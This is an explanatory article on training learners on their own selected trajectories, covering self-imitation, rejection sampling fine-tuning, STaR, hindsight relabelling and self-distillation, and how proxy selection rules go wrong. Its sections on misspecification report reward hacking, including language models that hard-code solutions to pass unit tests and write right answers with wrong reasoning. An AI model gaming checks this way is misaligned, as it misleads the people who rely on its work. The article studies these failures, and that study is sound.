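# Proxy objectives and reward misspecification when learning from self-generated data

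## What does it mean for a learner to train on its own trajectories?

Many machine-learning systems improve by training on their own output. A program attempts a task many times, a rule selects some of the attempts, and training makes the program more likely to repeat what it did in those. Developers use this method for robots, for software agents that operate phones and computers, and for the language models behind chatbots. It saves them from collecting human examples, which are expensive and in limited supply. But the results depend heavily on the selection rule, which is usually something easy to apply, such as a count of steps or an automatic test. If the rule selects attempts that don't serve the designers' real goal, the program learns to repeat them.

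The terms *policy* and *trajectory* come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and feedback. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to choose its next action. In a maze, the policy takes the learner's position (the *state*) and assigns a probability to each possible move. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A *trajectory* is one complete attempt. In the maze, it includes every state and action from start to finish, and for a language model, it is all the tokens of one answer.

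A *reward* is a number that the learner receives for a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards often count for less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a learner in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, if it exits on its tenth move, and about 0.14 if it exits on its twentieth.

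Most reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly to raise its expected return. *Behaviour cloning* is simpler. The developer records the states a skilled demonstrator encounters and the actions they take, then trains the network to give those actions a high probability in those states. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrator's actions as the labels. It doesn't use reward, so a network cloned from a careless driver will drive carelessly.

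A learner can also clone its own behavior, using its past trajectories as *self-generated demonstrations*. This is called *self-imitation*. Copying all the trajectories equally would only reproduce the policy the learner already has, so any improvement has to come from leaving some out or weighting some more heavily than others.

### The loop

Training of this kind repeats four steps.

1. The current policy generates a batch of attempts.
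2. A scoring procedure measures each attempt.
3. A *selection rule* uses the scores to decide which attempts become training data, or how heavily each one counts.
4. Behaviour cloning on the selected attempts changes the policy, and the changed policy generates the next batch.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a version that follows these steps almost exactly. In each round, the robot makes a fixed number of attempts with its current policy, and the developers keep those that reached the goal. They then retrain the policy on the successful attempts from all rounds so far, along with a set of expert demonstrations.

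Language models can be trained in much the same way. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models using 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. The model sampled many solutions to each problem, an automatic check marked each one right or wrong, and the right ones became the training set (a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning). The resulting models beat models trained on human-written solutions. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and the researchers suggest that the models may have been overfitting to a small set of problems.

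The rule for selecting trajectories can change what a learner is trained to do, even if everything else about training stays the same. Suppose a learner is placed in a maze with pits, and each episode ends when it reaches the exit, falls into a pit or has used fifty moves. Before training, it makes a hundred attempts, of which ten reach the exit, thirty end in a pit and sixty run out of moves. One designer keeps the attempts that reached the exit and has ten demonstrations of a way out. Another assumes that shorter attempts are better, which is true among successful attempts, as the two returns above show. She keeps the ten shortest, but most of them end in a pit, because falling into a pit takes fewer moves than finding the exit. Cloning cannot correct her selection, because it treats every action in a kept trajectory as the right one.

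Suppose a model is asked for the original price of a coat that sells for 80 dollars after a 20 per cent discount. In eight attempts, it gives the correct answer, 100 dollars, three times. The other five times it adds 20 per cent to 80 and answers 96. A rule that compares answers with a key keeps the three correct solutions for training, while a rule that keeps the most common answer keeps the five wrong ones. A rule that keeps the shortest solution could keep a right or wrong one, depending on which method the model writes out more briefly.

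### Why designers settle for proxies

The *true objective* is what the designers want from the learner, whether or not anyone can measure it easily. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The answer key in the coat example comes close to the true objective, so one might ask why anyone would use anything else.

The true measure of success is often too slow or too expensive to use in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot whose real goal is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgment for every training example, so training has to rely on questions that are easier to answer, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Other goals are hard to measure at all. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives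 the example of a recommendation system meant to serve its users' well-being, which engineers replace with click-through rates or watch time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that models meant to surpass humans will have to train on questions whose answers humans may not know, so the models must assess their own outputs.

Length is a popular criterion because counting steps takes no judgement, but developers use it in opposite directions. The recipe in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) uses a judge model to pick the most concise and accurate of several attempts that agree, and discards any attempt whose final answer exceeds 1,024 tokens. *Iris* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, keeps only trajectories with at least a set number of tool calls, on the grounds that shorter ones come from questions a direct lookup could resolve. Other length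 limits are mainly technical, such as the 32,768-token ceiling in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026). The data-analysis and *ML-AutoResearch* recipes filter a teacher model's trajectories, but a developer can apply the same filters to a learner's own. Since some developers favor short trajectories and others reject them, length alone can hardly measure quality.

Agreement among a model's own samples is an attractive signal because it needs no answer key. The hope is that right answers will agree while wrong ones differ from one another. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) also used agreement to choose questions. The model wrote new ones, and the developers kept those on which its sampled answers converged. Agreement fails as a signal in cases like the coat problem, where most of the wrong answers make the same mistake.

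Passing a test is arguably the closest of the three to measuring the real objective. Singh and colleagues chose maths and programming because a computer can mark the output. But flawed outputs can still pass. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions language models that produce hard-coded solutions, which pass the unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) without being correct programs in general. Singh and colleagues found a related problem in preliminary experiments. When they showed the model the correct answer and asked for a solution leading to it, they got many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

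The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other filters in use, which select trajectories by their structure, by another model's grade or by the learner's self-assessment.

### How a proxy goes wrong

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward or selection rule used in training and the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count a proxy as misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. By that standard, nearly every proxy is misspecified. Misspecification can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a learner scores well on the proxy but fails the true objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting misspecification. A stricter usage, which Wang and colleagues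 trace to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), reserves the term for cases where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective.

A misspecified proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, and training on five of them lowered the true reward. One of the four harmless proxies was for an Atari game in which the player flies a plane and scores by shooting. The proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points at checkpoints, so the true reward rose too.

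Three different faults can lie behind a failure, and they call for different remedies.

Some proxies are wrong before any training happens. In the pit maze, most of the shortest episodes in the first batch are falls. Majority agreement on the coat problem is also wrong from the start. This fault is the easiest to catch, because a designer will see it by inspecting a few dozen selected attempts.

Other proxies track the goal well until the learner is optimised against them. This is *Goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with their cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the robot's success is proportional to the bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Similarly, exam marks normally reflect knowledge, but less so once students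 have a strong enough reason to cheat.

In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged onto the highway by slowing the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. Speed and commute time were roughly interchangeable measures of congestion only for the weaker policies. An early check of a proxy can therefore be accurate without showing whether the proxy will still work for stronger policies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of the same problem, in which a reward looks predictive in the training data but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

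Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on imperfect proxies in a wide range of small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, while increasing the strength of optimisation. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. That is common enough to worry about, though it did not happen in most runs. The figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of the rate in any particular application.

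A correct measure can also be applied to too narrow a set of tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that a city that finds it too expensive to monitor every road might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets. Amodei and colleagues describe a related fault in the training data. A robot that has learned to clean offices well may use the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Auditing the scores will not reveal the problem, because the scores are accurate. Somebody has to check which roads or tasks have no scores.

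### What is particular to self-generated data

All of these faults can occur in any system that learns from a measure. A learner that trains on its own trajectories has a further difficulty, because its data change during training. If 2 per cent of a fixed collection of human demonstrations are bad, that share stays the same however long training runs. When a learner generates its own data, training on the selected trajectories changes the policy that produces the next batch, so the share of bad trajectories can change too.

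In the coat example, after training on five solutions with the answer 96, the model gives 96 more often, perhaps seven times in eight. This increases the majority for 96, so the next selection contains 96 again, and after a few rounds the model may never answer 100. Even an answer key wouldn't help then, because selection can only choose among attempts that the policy produced. Amodei and colleagues describe the same dynamic in advertising. An algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type makes them even more popular, until a brief burst of clicks turns into permanent dominance.

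Selection errors compound in this way only if the selection rule favours them. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of right answers still goes up, even though the checker makes mistakes in every round. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports this kind of improvement in a domain where checking an answer takes almost no effort. The share of tasks on which at least one of eight samples passed the check rose in both rounds of self-training. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) isolates the checker's role in code generation by changing the filter while keeping the training procedure fixed. It attributes the resulting differences to the filter's precision, the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct.

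A checker's error rates may change as the learner changes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used one fixed model to check maths answers from students of different sizes. It accepted 12 per cent of the smallest student's wrong answers and 55 per cent of those from a student 28 times larger, whose mistakes were presumably subtler. They then ran a training loop in which a teacher model corrected the answers that the checker rejected, and the student learned from the corrections. The error rate estimated using the checker stayed near 3 per cent, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. This shows that a loop can go wrong while every number computed from its own checker looks fine. However, it is a single training run, and the student learned from a teacher's corrections rather than its own accepted answers, so it does not demonstrate the compounding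 in the coat example.

Developers have some ways to slow the drift. Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model in each round, which keeps the network from moving far from it. But the latest policy still generated the data, so a mistaken selection in one round could affect the next. The expert demonstrations in the robot experiment limit drift more reliably because no selection rule is applied to them. *ColorAgent* (2025), a system for operating phones, sends any trajectory that fails an automatic check to a human, who finds and corrects the faulty step before the trajectory joins the training data. But a bad trajectory that passes every check enters the training set without this review.

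## Which methods turn a learner's own trajectories into demonstrations?

The methods differ mainly in how they select trajectories, and every selection rule relies on an assumption about what makes a trajectory good. In games and robot control, the environment usually supplies a reward, so most rules start from the return. Developers of language models can often check only the final answer, and their rules are simpler.

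### Copying actions that turned out better than expected

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, proposed that a learner should copy a past action only if it led to a higher return than the learner expected. Their method needs a policy π and a *value function* V, a network that estimates the return the learner will collect from a given state. After each episode, the program works out the return R that followed every action. It then stores the state, the action and R in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience. The loss for a stored action is

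L = −log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

The first factor is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, which falls as the action becomes more probable. The second is a weight equal to the amount by which the return exceeded the estimate, or zero if the return fell short. A separate loss, ½ max(R − V(s), 0)², pulls the estimate V(s) up towards the return R.

In the maze with pits, the learner stands at the start, its four moves are equally likely, and V is 0.20. In one stored attempt it went left and reached the exit on its tenth move, for a return of 0.39, so the weight is 0.19. The network computes its probabilities from four scores, one per move. A gradient step of size 1 on those scores raises the score for "left" by 0.19 × 0.75, or 0.14, and lowers each of the others by 0.19 × 0.25, or 0.05. The probability of going left rises from 25 to about 29 per cent. If the value update has a step size of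 0.5, V rises from 0.20 to about 0.30, which halves the weight of this attempt next time. An attempt that exited on the twentieth move, with a return of 0.14, has a weight of 0, and so do the falls, which return 0. This rule therefore avoids the mistake of the designer who kept the ten shortest episodes.

Poor attempts stay in the buffer, but the program almost never draws them because it samples stored actions with probability proportional to their weight. It also stops copying an attempt that once beat expectations when V rises above that attempt's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside the copying. In the Atari experiments, Oh and colleagues made four self-imitation updates for each ordinary one.

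The justification for these methods assumes a deterministic environment. If the same actions always have the same results, the learner can repeat any return it got once, so that return is a lower bound on the best possible return from that state. The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. A lucky win exceeds the learner's value estimate, so the learner copies the gamble, while losses from the same gamble get zero weight.

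On 49 Atari games, adding self-imitation to a standard algorithm improved the score on 35 and raised the median score from 96 to 139 per cent of human performance. *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to pick up a key before opening a door, shows how self-imitation helps. The standard learner sometimes picked up the key by chance but didn't learn to do so reliably. The self-imitating learner repeated its successful attempts, so it spent more time exploring with the key and found the door.

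The method also has two weaknesses that recur in nearly everything below. First, the learner has nothing to copy if it never receives a reward, as happened on *Venture*. Second, it can get stuck with an inferior tactic. This happened on a few games, such as *Star Gunner*, after fast early learning, and weakening the self-imitation late in training fixed it. In a small grid world with a distant treasure and two apples near the start, many learners collected only the apples. Only the learner that combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states consistently learned to collect everything.

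### Learning a reward from the best attempts

Behaviour cloning needs a lot of data, and a learner may have only a handful of good attempts. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) instead uses those attempts to train a reward function. The program keeps only the K episodes with the highest returns so far. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to output a number D near 1 for state-action pairs from the current policy and near 0 for pairs from the stored episodes. The policy gets a reward of −log D at each step. A step that resembles the stored episodes, with D = 0.1, gets 2.3, while one that looks like the current policy's own, with D = 0.9, gets 0.1. As the policy improves, new episodes replace old ones in the store, which changes what the discriminator is trained to recognise.

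This method is appealing because it produces a reward at every step, even if the environment gives one only at the end. Guo and colleagues added the learned reward to the real one and tested the combination on simulated walking and swimming robots. It beat direct cloning of the same top-K episodes on most tasks, and it also beat Oh and colleagues' method. But the learned reward measures resemblance to past episodes, whatever they contain. In a simple test where the learner steers a point towards valuable objects and away from harmful ones, the first stored episodes hit several harmful objects, and the discriminator rewarded the policy for going to the same area. This helped, because the area also held the best objects. The policy collected two of them, while the standard algorithm collected one, though two was still not the best possible result. Also, because −log D is always positive, an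 episode can accumulate more reward just by lasting longer.

Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) independently developed essentially the same method in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* and described three cases in which it fails. If a robot has never reached the goal of its maze, it has only zero-reward episodes to imitate. If the maze has a lesser goal that is easier to find, the robot's stored episodes become mostly routes to that goal, and imitating them drives it further towards the same place. If two slot machines pay out at nearly equal rates, the best past results will include wins from both, so copying them won't reveal which machine is better. Gangwani and colleagues respond by training a group of policies at once and pushing them to visit different states, which makes it more likely that at least one will find the better goal.

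### Ranking whole episodes

A learner that has never been rewarded needs some other reason to prefer one attempt over another. Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Rank the Episodes*, supplied one for mazes whose layout changes in every episode. Their method, RAPID, gives each episode a score

S = w₀ S_ext + w₁ S_local + w₂ S_global

S_ext is the total reward from the environment. S_local is the number of distinct states in the episode divided by the total number of states. S_global is the average of 1/√N(s) over the episode, where N(s) is how many times the learner has visited state s across all of training, so rarely visited states raise it. The designer sets the three weights.

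Suppose two episodes of 50 states both miss the exit. One covers 40 distinct positions and has an S_local of 0.8. The other goes back and forth between ten positions and has an S_local of 0.2. Only the first is worth copying. RAPID assigns each episode's score to every state-action pair in it, keeps the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores and trains the policy on them by behaviour cloning, again alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

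Zha and colleagues write that the two exploration scores are "not true objectives" and could harm final performance if the learner maximised them as rewards. This is one of their reasons for using the scores to choose demonstrations instead. Their experiments support this choice. A variant that used the combined score as a reward failed in almost every maze, as did a variant that kept the buffer but dropped the ranking.

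How well the stand-in can replace the real reward depends on the task. In a maze of twelve large rooms, RAPID reached an average return of 0.64. Removing the environment's reward from the score lowered the return only to 0.61, but removing S_local lowered it to 0.001. In the hardest maze that requires finding a key, removing the environment's reward from the score cut the return from 0.47 to 0.04. Visiting many different places is nearly the whole task in the first maze, because the exit lies at the end of a chain of rooms, but evidently not in the maze with the key.

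Among successful episodes, S_ext ranks faster ones higher. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward for these mazes as 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t is the step on which the learner finishes and t_max is the step limit. In the twelve-room maze, where the limit is 240 steps, finishing on step 60 gives a reward of 0.78 and finishing on step 180 gives 0.33. This preference for speed is harmless here because failures get no reward. S_local, however, can give failures a high score. A learner that walks straight into a pit after four moves never visits a position twice, so it gets a perfect 1, though the mazes in the RAPID experiments had no pits.

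RAPID also scores each episode only once, when the learner produces it. Early in training almost every state is new, so an early episode can get a high S_global and stay in the buffer long after its states have become familiar. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs may never leave the buffer even when they are out of date. It is also unclear whether ranking by quality picks the best demonstrations. Andres and colleagues used RAPID to collect trajectories at three stages of training and then trained new learners on them. In two platform games, the variety of the trajectories mattered more than their quality.

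### Relabelling failures with the goal they reached

Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a block to point A, but the block ends up at point B. The attempt failed, but it still demonstrates how to push a block to B. *Hindsight relabelling* uses such attempts to train policies that take the goal as an input. It replaces the intended goal g in the record with a goal g′ that the learner reached, then recalculates the rewards. This can give a learner that almost never succeeds a steady supply of successful examples.

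The best-known version feeds relabelled experience to ordinary reinforcement learning. Dai, Liu and Bharath (2020), in *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight*, turned it into imitation. For each action in an episode, they compare the return R under the original goal with the return R′ under the position reached at the end. Their imitation loss amounts to

L = −log π(a | s, g′) if R′ > R, and 0 otherwise

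In the simulated robot tasks, each step gives a reward of −1 unless the object is at the goal, so a failed attempt of 50 steps has an undiscounted return of −50. If the block arrives at B on the last step, relabelling raises the return to −49, and every action passes the filter. Later in training, the robot often reaches the real goal. Relabelling doesn't improve the return of those episodes, so the filter discards their actions. The fraction of actions that pass also sets the weight of the imitation loss, so imitation has less influence as the robot improves.

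Dai and colleagues tested this filter, which they call the trajectory selection module, by removing it. In three of the four robot tasks (reaching, pushing, and picking up and placing an object), performance without the filter rose at first and then fell. In the fourth, FetchSlide, where the robot has to slide a puck to a target, the robot learned faster and performed better without the filter. They suggest that real successes are so rare in this task that the robot benefits from every relabelled attempt. That is plausible, but removing the filter also affects how strongly the robot imitates. All actions then pass, so by the paper's formula the imitation weight stays at 1 throughout training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing better examples from the effect of imitating less as training goes on.

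The full method succeeded in 98 per cent of pushing attempts and 81 per cent of sliding attempts. Without relabelling, the standard algorithm alone succeeded in 7 and 8 per cent. Adding Oh and colleagues' self-imitation to it, still without relabelling, gave 7 and 1 per cent, because there were hardly any successes to imitate.

A higher return after relabelling is still weak evidence that an attempt is worth copying. If the arm never touches the block, the block ends where it started. Relabelling makes that position the goal, so the block is at the goal throughout, the return is 0, and the arm's aimless movements pass the filter as a demonstration.

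*Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis, 2025) introduces Goal-SAGAIL, which compares a learner's attempts with outside demonstrations. Training starts with a store of demonstrations from a mediocre expert, 10 for tasks with a robot arm and 400 for tasks in which a robot hand turns an object. When the learner succeeds at a task, the program finds the demonstration with the most similar starting position and goal, and adds the learner's attempt to the store if it has a higher return. If no demonstration is similar enough for a fair comparison, the program adds the attempt anyway. Once the store is full, the program removes the oldest entries first. A discriminator then learns from the store as in the adversarial method, and the program also applies hindsight relabelling.

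Accepting attempts at unfamiliar goals without a comparison addresses a gap in the expert's demonstrations. Kuang and colleagues had kept only their expert's successes, and they found that these demonstrations therefore covered the simpler goals well and the harder ones poorly. Their method learned faster than three alternatives on all four simulated tasks, though only slightly faster when the hand had to turn a block. Because attempts at unfamiliar goals skip the comparison, the success test is essential. Kuang and colleagues' description restricts the rule to successful attempts, but their pseudo-code doesn't check for success. A programmer who followed the pseudo-code literally would store any failure at a sufficiently unusual goal as an expert demonstration.

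### Keeping answers that pass a check

Methods for language models usually keep an answer if it passes a test. The idea goes back to *expert iteration*, which Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves, and a search program looks ahead from these to find better ones. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search chose, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. For language models, the search often just means sampling many answers and checking them.

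STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applied the cycle to written reasoning in 2022. Eric Zelikman and colleagues started with a model, a set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples.

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning if the final answer is correct.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks again. If the new reasoning arrives at that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint from the record.
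4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* leaves out the hints and trains only on the sampled answers that pass the test, in one or more rounds. Singh and colleagues used it on PaLM 2, and it is still used in large training pipelines. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's technical report on a model for robots and other physical agents, lists pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning, followed by a stage that produces reasoning data by rejection sampling.

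Although it looks like supervised learning, rejection sampling fine-tuning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Give a correct answer y to question x a reward r of 1, and a wrong one a reward of 0. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(y|x) × r over all possible answers. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = E[ r × ∇log π(y|x) ]

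This is the basic *policy gradient*. To estimate it, the program samples n answers and averages the term in brackets. Every wrong answer contributes zero. If k answers are correct, what remains is 1/n times the sum of ∇log π(y|x) over those k answers. Fine-tuning on the correct answers takes a step along 1/k times the same sum. The two steps have the same direction and differ only in length. (This is exact for the first step. After that, the policy has changed and the answers come from an older version of it.)

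So rejection sampling has no negative examples. In the coat problem, the model gave the right answer three times in eight. Rejection sampling gives those three solutions a weight of 1 and the other five, which added 20 per cent, a weight of 0. The wrong answer, 96, becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. Many other methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compare each reward with the average for the same question, here 0.375. In the simplest version, a correct solution gets a weight of 0.625 and a wrong one −0.375, so training directly lowers the probability of the five wrong solutions. Subtracting this average hardly changes the direction of learning over many batches, but it does change the update from each batch.

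Giving failed samples zero weight also tilts the training data towards easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, ten samples of each will yield about nine solutions to the first and one to the second, so the model mostly practises what it can already do. GRPO gives no weight to a problem when all its samples are correct, since none of them beats the average, but rejection sampling keeps them all. A problem that the model solves only 2 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of yielding a correct solution in eight tries, so it will usually be missing from the training set.

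One remedy is to limit how many solutions each problem can contribute; Singh and colleagues allow at most ten. This balances the training data across the problems the model can solve, but doesn't add any that it never solves. STaR can add those by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, but the model may then write reasoning that doesn't lead to that answer. Singh and colleagues saw this flaw when they tried showing the answer. Sampling more answers to hard problems avoids the flaw, but the number of samples needed grows quickly as the success rate falls.

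### Replaying successes in language-model agents

Like a learner in a large maze, a language model that uses tools over many steps succeeds rarely and only at the end. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Oh and colleagues' method to such models. It replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, and an attempt enters the buffer if its reward is above that average.

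The average goes out of date as the model improves, so the program checks again before reusing an attempt. It subtracts the median of recent group averages from the stored reward and, if the result is still positive, uses it as the attempt's weight. A success that earned 1 has a weight of 0.8 when the median is 0.2, but only 0.3 once the median has risen to 0.7. By then, the program no longer uses an attempt that earned partial credit of 0.5. However, the median covers all recent tasks, so partial progress on a hard task is compared with results on easy ones.

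Self-imitation in its original form trained the model repeatedly on its few successes, so it became overconfident in those actions and stopped trying others. Qin and colleagues describe this as a collapse of *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. To counter it, they keep the weight of self-imitation low at first and raise it gradually, and they exclude some tokens about which the model is already overconfident.

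Qin and colleagues used the opposite schedule for a second proxy, a small reward for each tool call to encourage tool use, which they reduced as training proceeded. Without the reward, a model learning to solve maths problems with code ran into errors early on and went back to reasoning in plain text. With a constant reward, it made so many calls that it ran out of room before giving its answer, and accuracy fell.

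On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, GRPO alone brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a success rate of 72.8 per cent. Self-imitation raised that to 77.3 per cent, and adding the tool-call reward raised it to 88.9. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, most of the gain came from self-imitation, which took the rate from 56.8 to 74.2 per cent. The tool-call reward didn't always help. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained with another algorithm, it lowered the WebShop rate from 87.5 to 83.8 per cent. (The paper reports a similar reversal on ALFWorld, but that row of its results repeats all seven figures given for a different model, so it's probably a copying error.)

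Self-imitation alone slightly lowered scores on the 2024 edition of a maths competition and raised them on the 2025 edition. Qin and colleagues link the drop to successful attempts that contained many tool calls. The model copied these calls whether or not they had contributed to the answer.

### Learning from the same model with more information

*On-policy self-distillation* doesn't select whole answers at all. One model plays two parts. As the student, it sees only the question x and samples an answer y. As the teacher, it sees the question together with extra information c, such as a worked solution or an error message. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the student's answer and, at each position t, gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

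L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each update holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and changes only the student.

In the coat problem, the student might write "80" and then give a probability of 60 per cent to multiplying by 1.2 and 30 per cent to dividing by 0.8. Given the worked solution, the same model might put 5 per cent on multiplying and 90 per cent on dividing. The update shifts the student towards dividing at the point where it was about to go wrong. Rejection sampling would have discarded the wrong answer, and GRPO would have given all its tokens the same negative weight. Self-distillation also works on problems that the student never solves, provided the extra information is good enough.

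The method assumes that the teacher's behaviour is worth copying in every respect. But the teacher's extra information can change the style of its answers as well as their accuracy. A model with the solution in its prompt may skip checks that a model without it needs, and the loss then trains the student to skip them too.

| Method | Selection rule | Proxy hidden in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Imitation Learning | Copy an action if its return beat the value estimate | One good result shows that the action is good, which luck can falsify |
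| Adversarial self-imitation | Store the K episodes with the highest returns and reward resemblance to them | Similarity to the best attempts so far |
| RAPID | Keep the state-action pairs from the episodes with the highest weighted scores | Variety and novelty of the states visited, and speed through the maze reward |
| Episodic Self-Imitation | Copy an action if relabelling the goal raises its return | Reaching some goal, even one the learner did nothing to reach |
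| Goal-SAGAIL | Add a success if it beats the most similar demonstration or if none is similar | Return relative to a mediocre expert, or mere unfamiliarity of the goal |
| Expert iteration | Copy the moves that a search prefers | The search program's own evaluation of a move |
| STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning | Keep an answer if it passes the check | A correct final answer stands for correct reasoning |
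| Self-imitation in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* | Replay an attempt if it beat its group's average and still beats the recent median | Everything in a successful attempt helped, including surplus tool calls |
| On-policy self-distillation | Use every answer and match the better-informed model at each token | What the model would write if it already had the extra information |

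## When does imitating selected trajectories make the learner better or worse?

Copying selected attempts can make a learner better or worse, depending on how the selection rule relates to the true objective. For one round of training, a short calculation is enough to determine which.

Suppose that a learner in some state takes action a with probability p(a). Let E be the property that decides which attempts become training data, and let P(E|a) be the probability that an attempt has it when the learner takes action a. The developers collect a very large number of attempts, keep those with E and train the policy until it copies them perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each action is

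p′(a) = p(a) × P(E|a) / P(E)

where P(E) is the share of all attempts that have the property. An action whose attempts have E twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. One whose attempts never have E disappears.

Now let q(a) be the probability that action a leads to true success. The learner's success rate is the average of q(a), weighted by how often it takes each action. Copying changes this rate by

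Σ p′(a) q(a) − Σ p(a) q(a) = [ Σ p(a) P(E|a) q(a) − P(E) × Σ p(a) q(a) ] / P(E)

The square bracket contains the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So

change in true success = Cov( P(E|a), P(success|a) ) / P(E)

The covariance is positive if the actions that tend to produce E also tend to succeed, and negative if they tend to fail. An imperfect checker can therefore still help if better actions pass it more often. If E doesn't depend on the action, as when developers keep every tenth attempt, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

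The covariance compares actions within one state, so its sign can differ from that of a correlation across a whole batch. Suppose a model gets easy questions right in a few lines and often gets hard ones wrong after a page of work. Across the batch, short solutions are right more often. But on any single question, short solutions may be wrong more often because they skip steps. If so, training on short solutions makes the model worse at every question.

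### Selecting on true success

If E is success itself, the covariance is the variance of success. A variance cannot be negative, so copying successes never lowers the success rate.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this guarantee amounts to. *Success conditioning* means imitating the actions taken along trajectories that ended in success. Rejection sampling fine-tuning does this when its check matches the true goal. Dividing the gain by the current success rate gives the relative gain, which is the variance of q(a) divided by the square of its average. Russo calls this quantity the *action-influence*. It is large when the learner tries a range of actions and the choice between them matters. It also equals the distance between the old and new policies, if the distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

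relative gain = action-influence = χ²(p′ ‖ p) = Σ (p′(a) − p(a))² / p(a)

In a task with many steps, this identity holds in every state for the gain from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. Russo proves that using the new policy throughout gives at least as large a relative gain from every state.

The gain can still be tiny. In Russo's example, a learner chooses between two slot machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If it pulls each arm half the time, it succeeds half the time. The worse arm produces 49.5 per cent of those successes and the better arm 50.5 per cent, so these become the learner's new probabilities of pulling each arm. The action-influence is 0.0001. Success conditioning does not make the learner worse here, but it raises the success rate by only 0.00005, which is 1 per cent of the gain from always pulling the better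 arm.

Russo also shows that success conditioning solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods look for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one, because data from the current policy provide little information about behaviour far from it. The designer usually sets this limit, but in success conditioning it is the average action-influence over the states on successful trajectories, so the data determine it.

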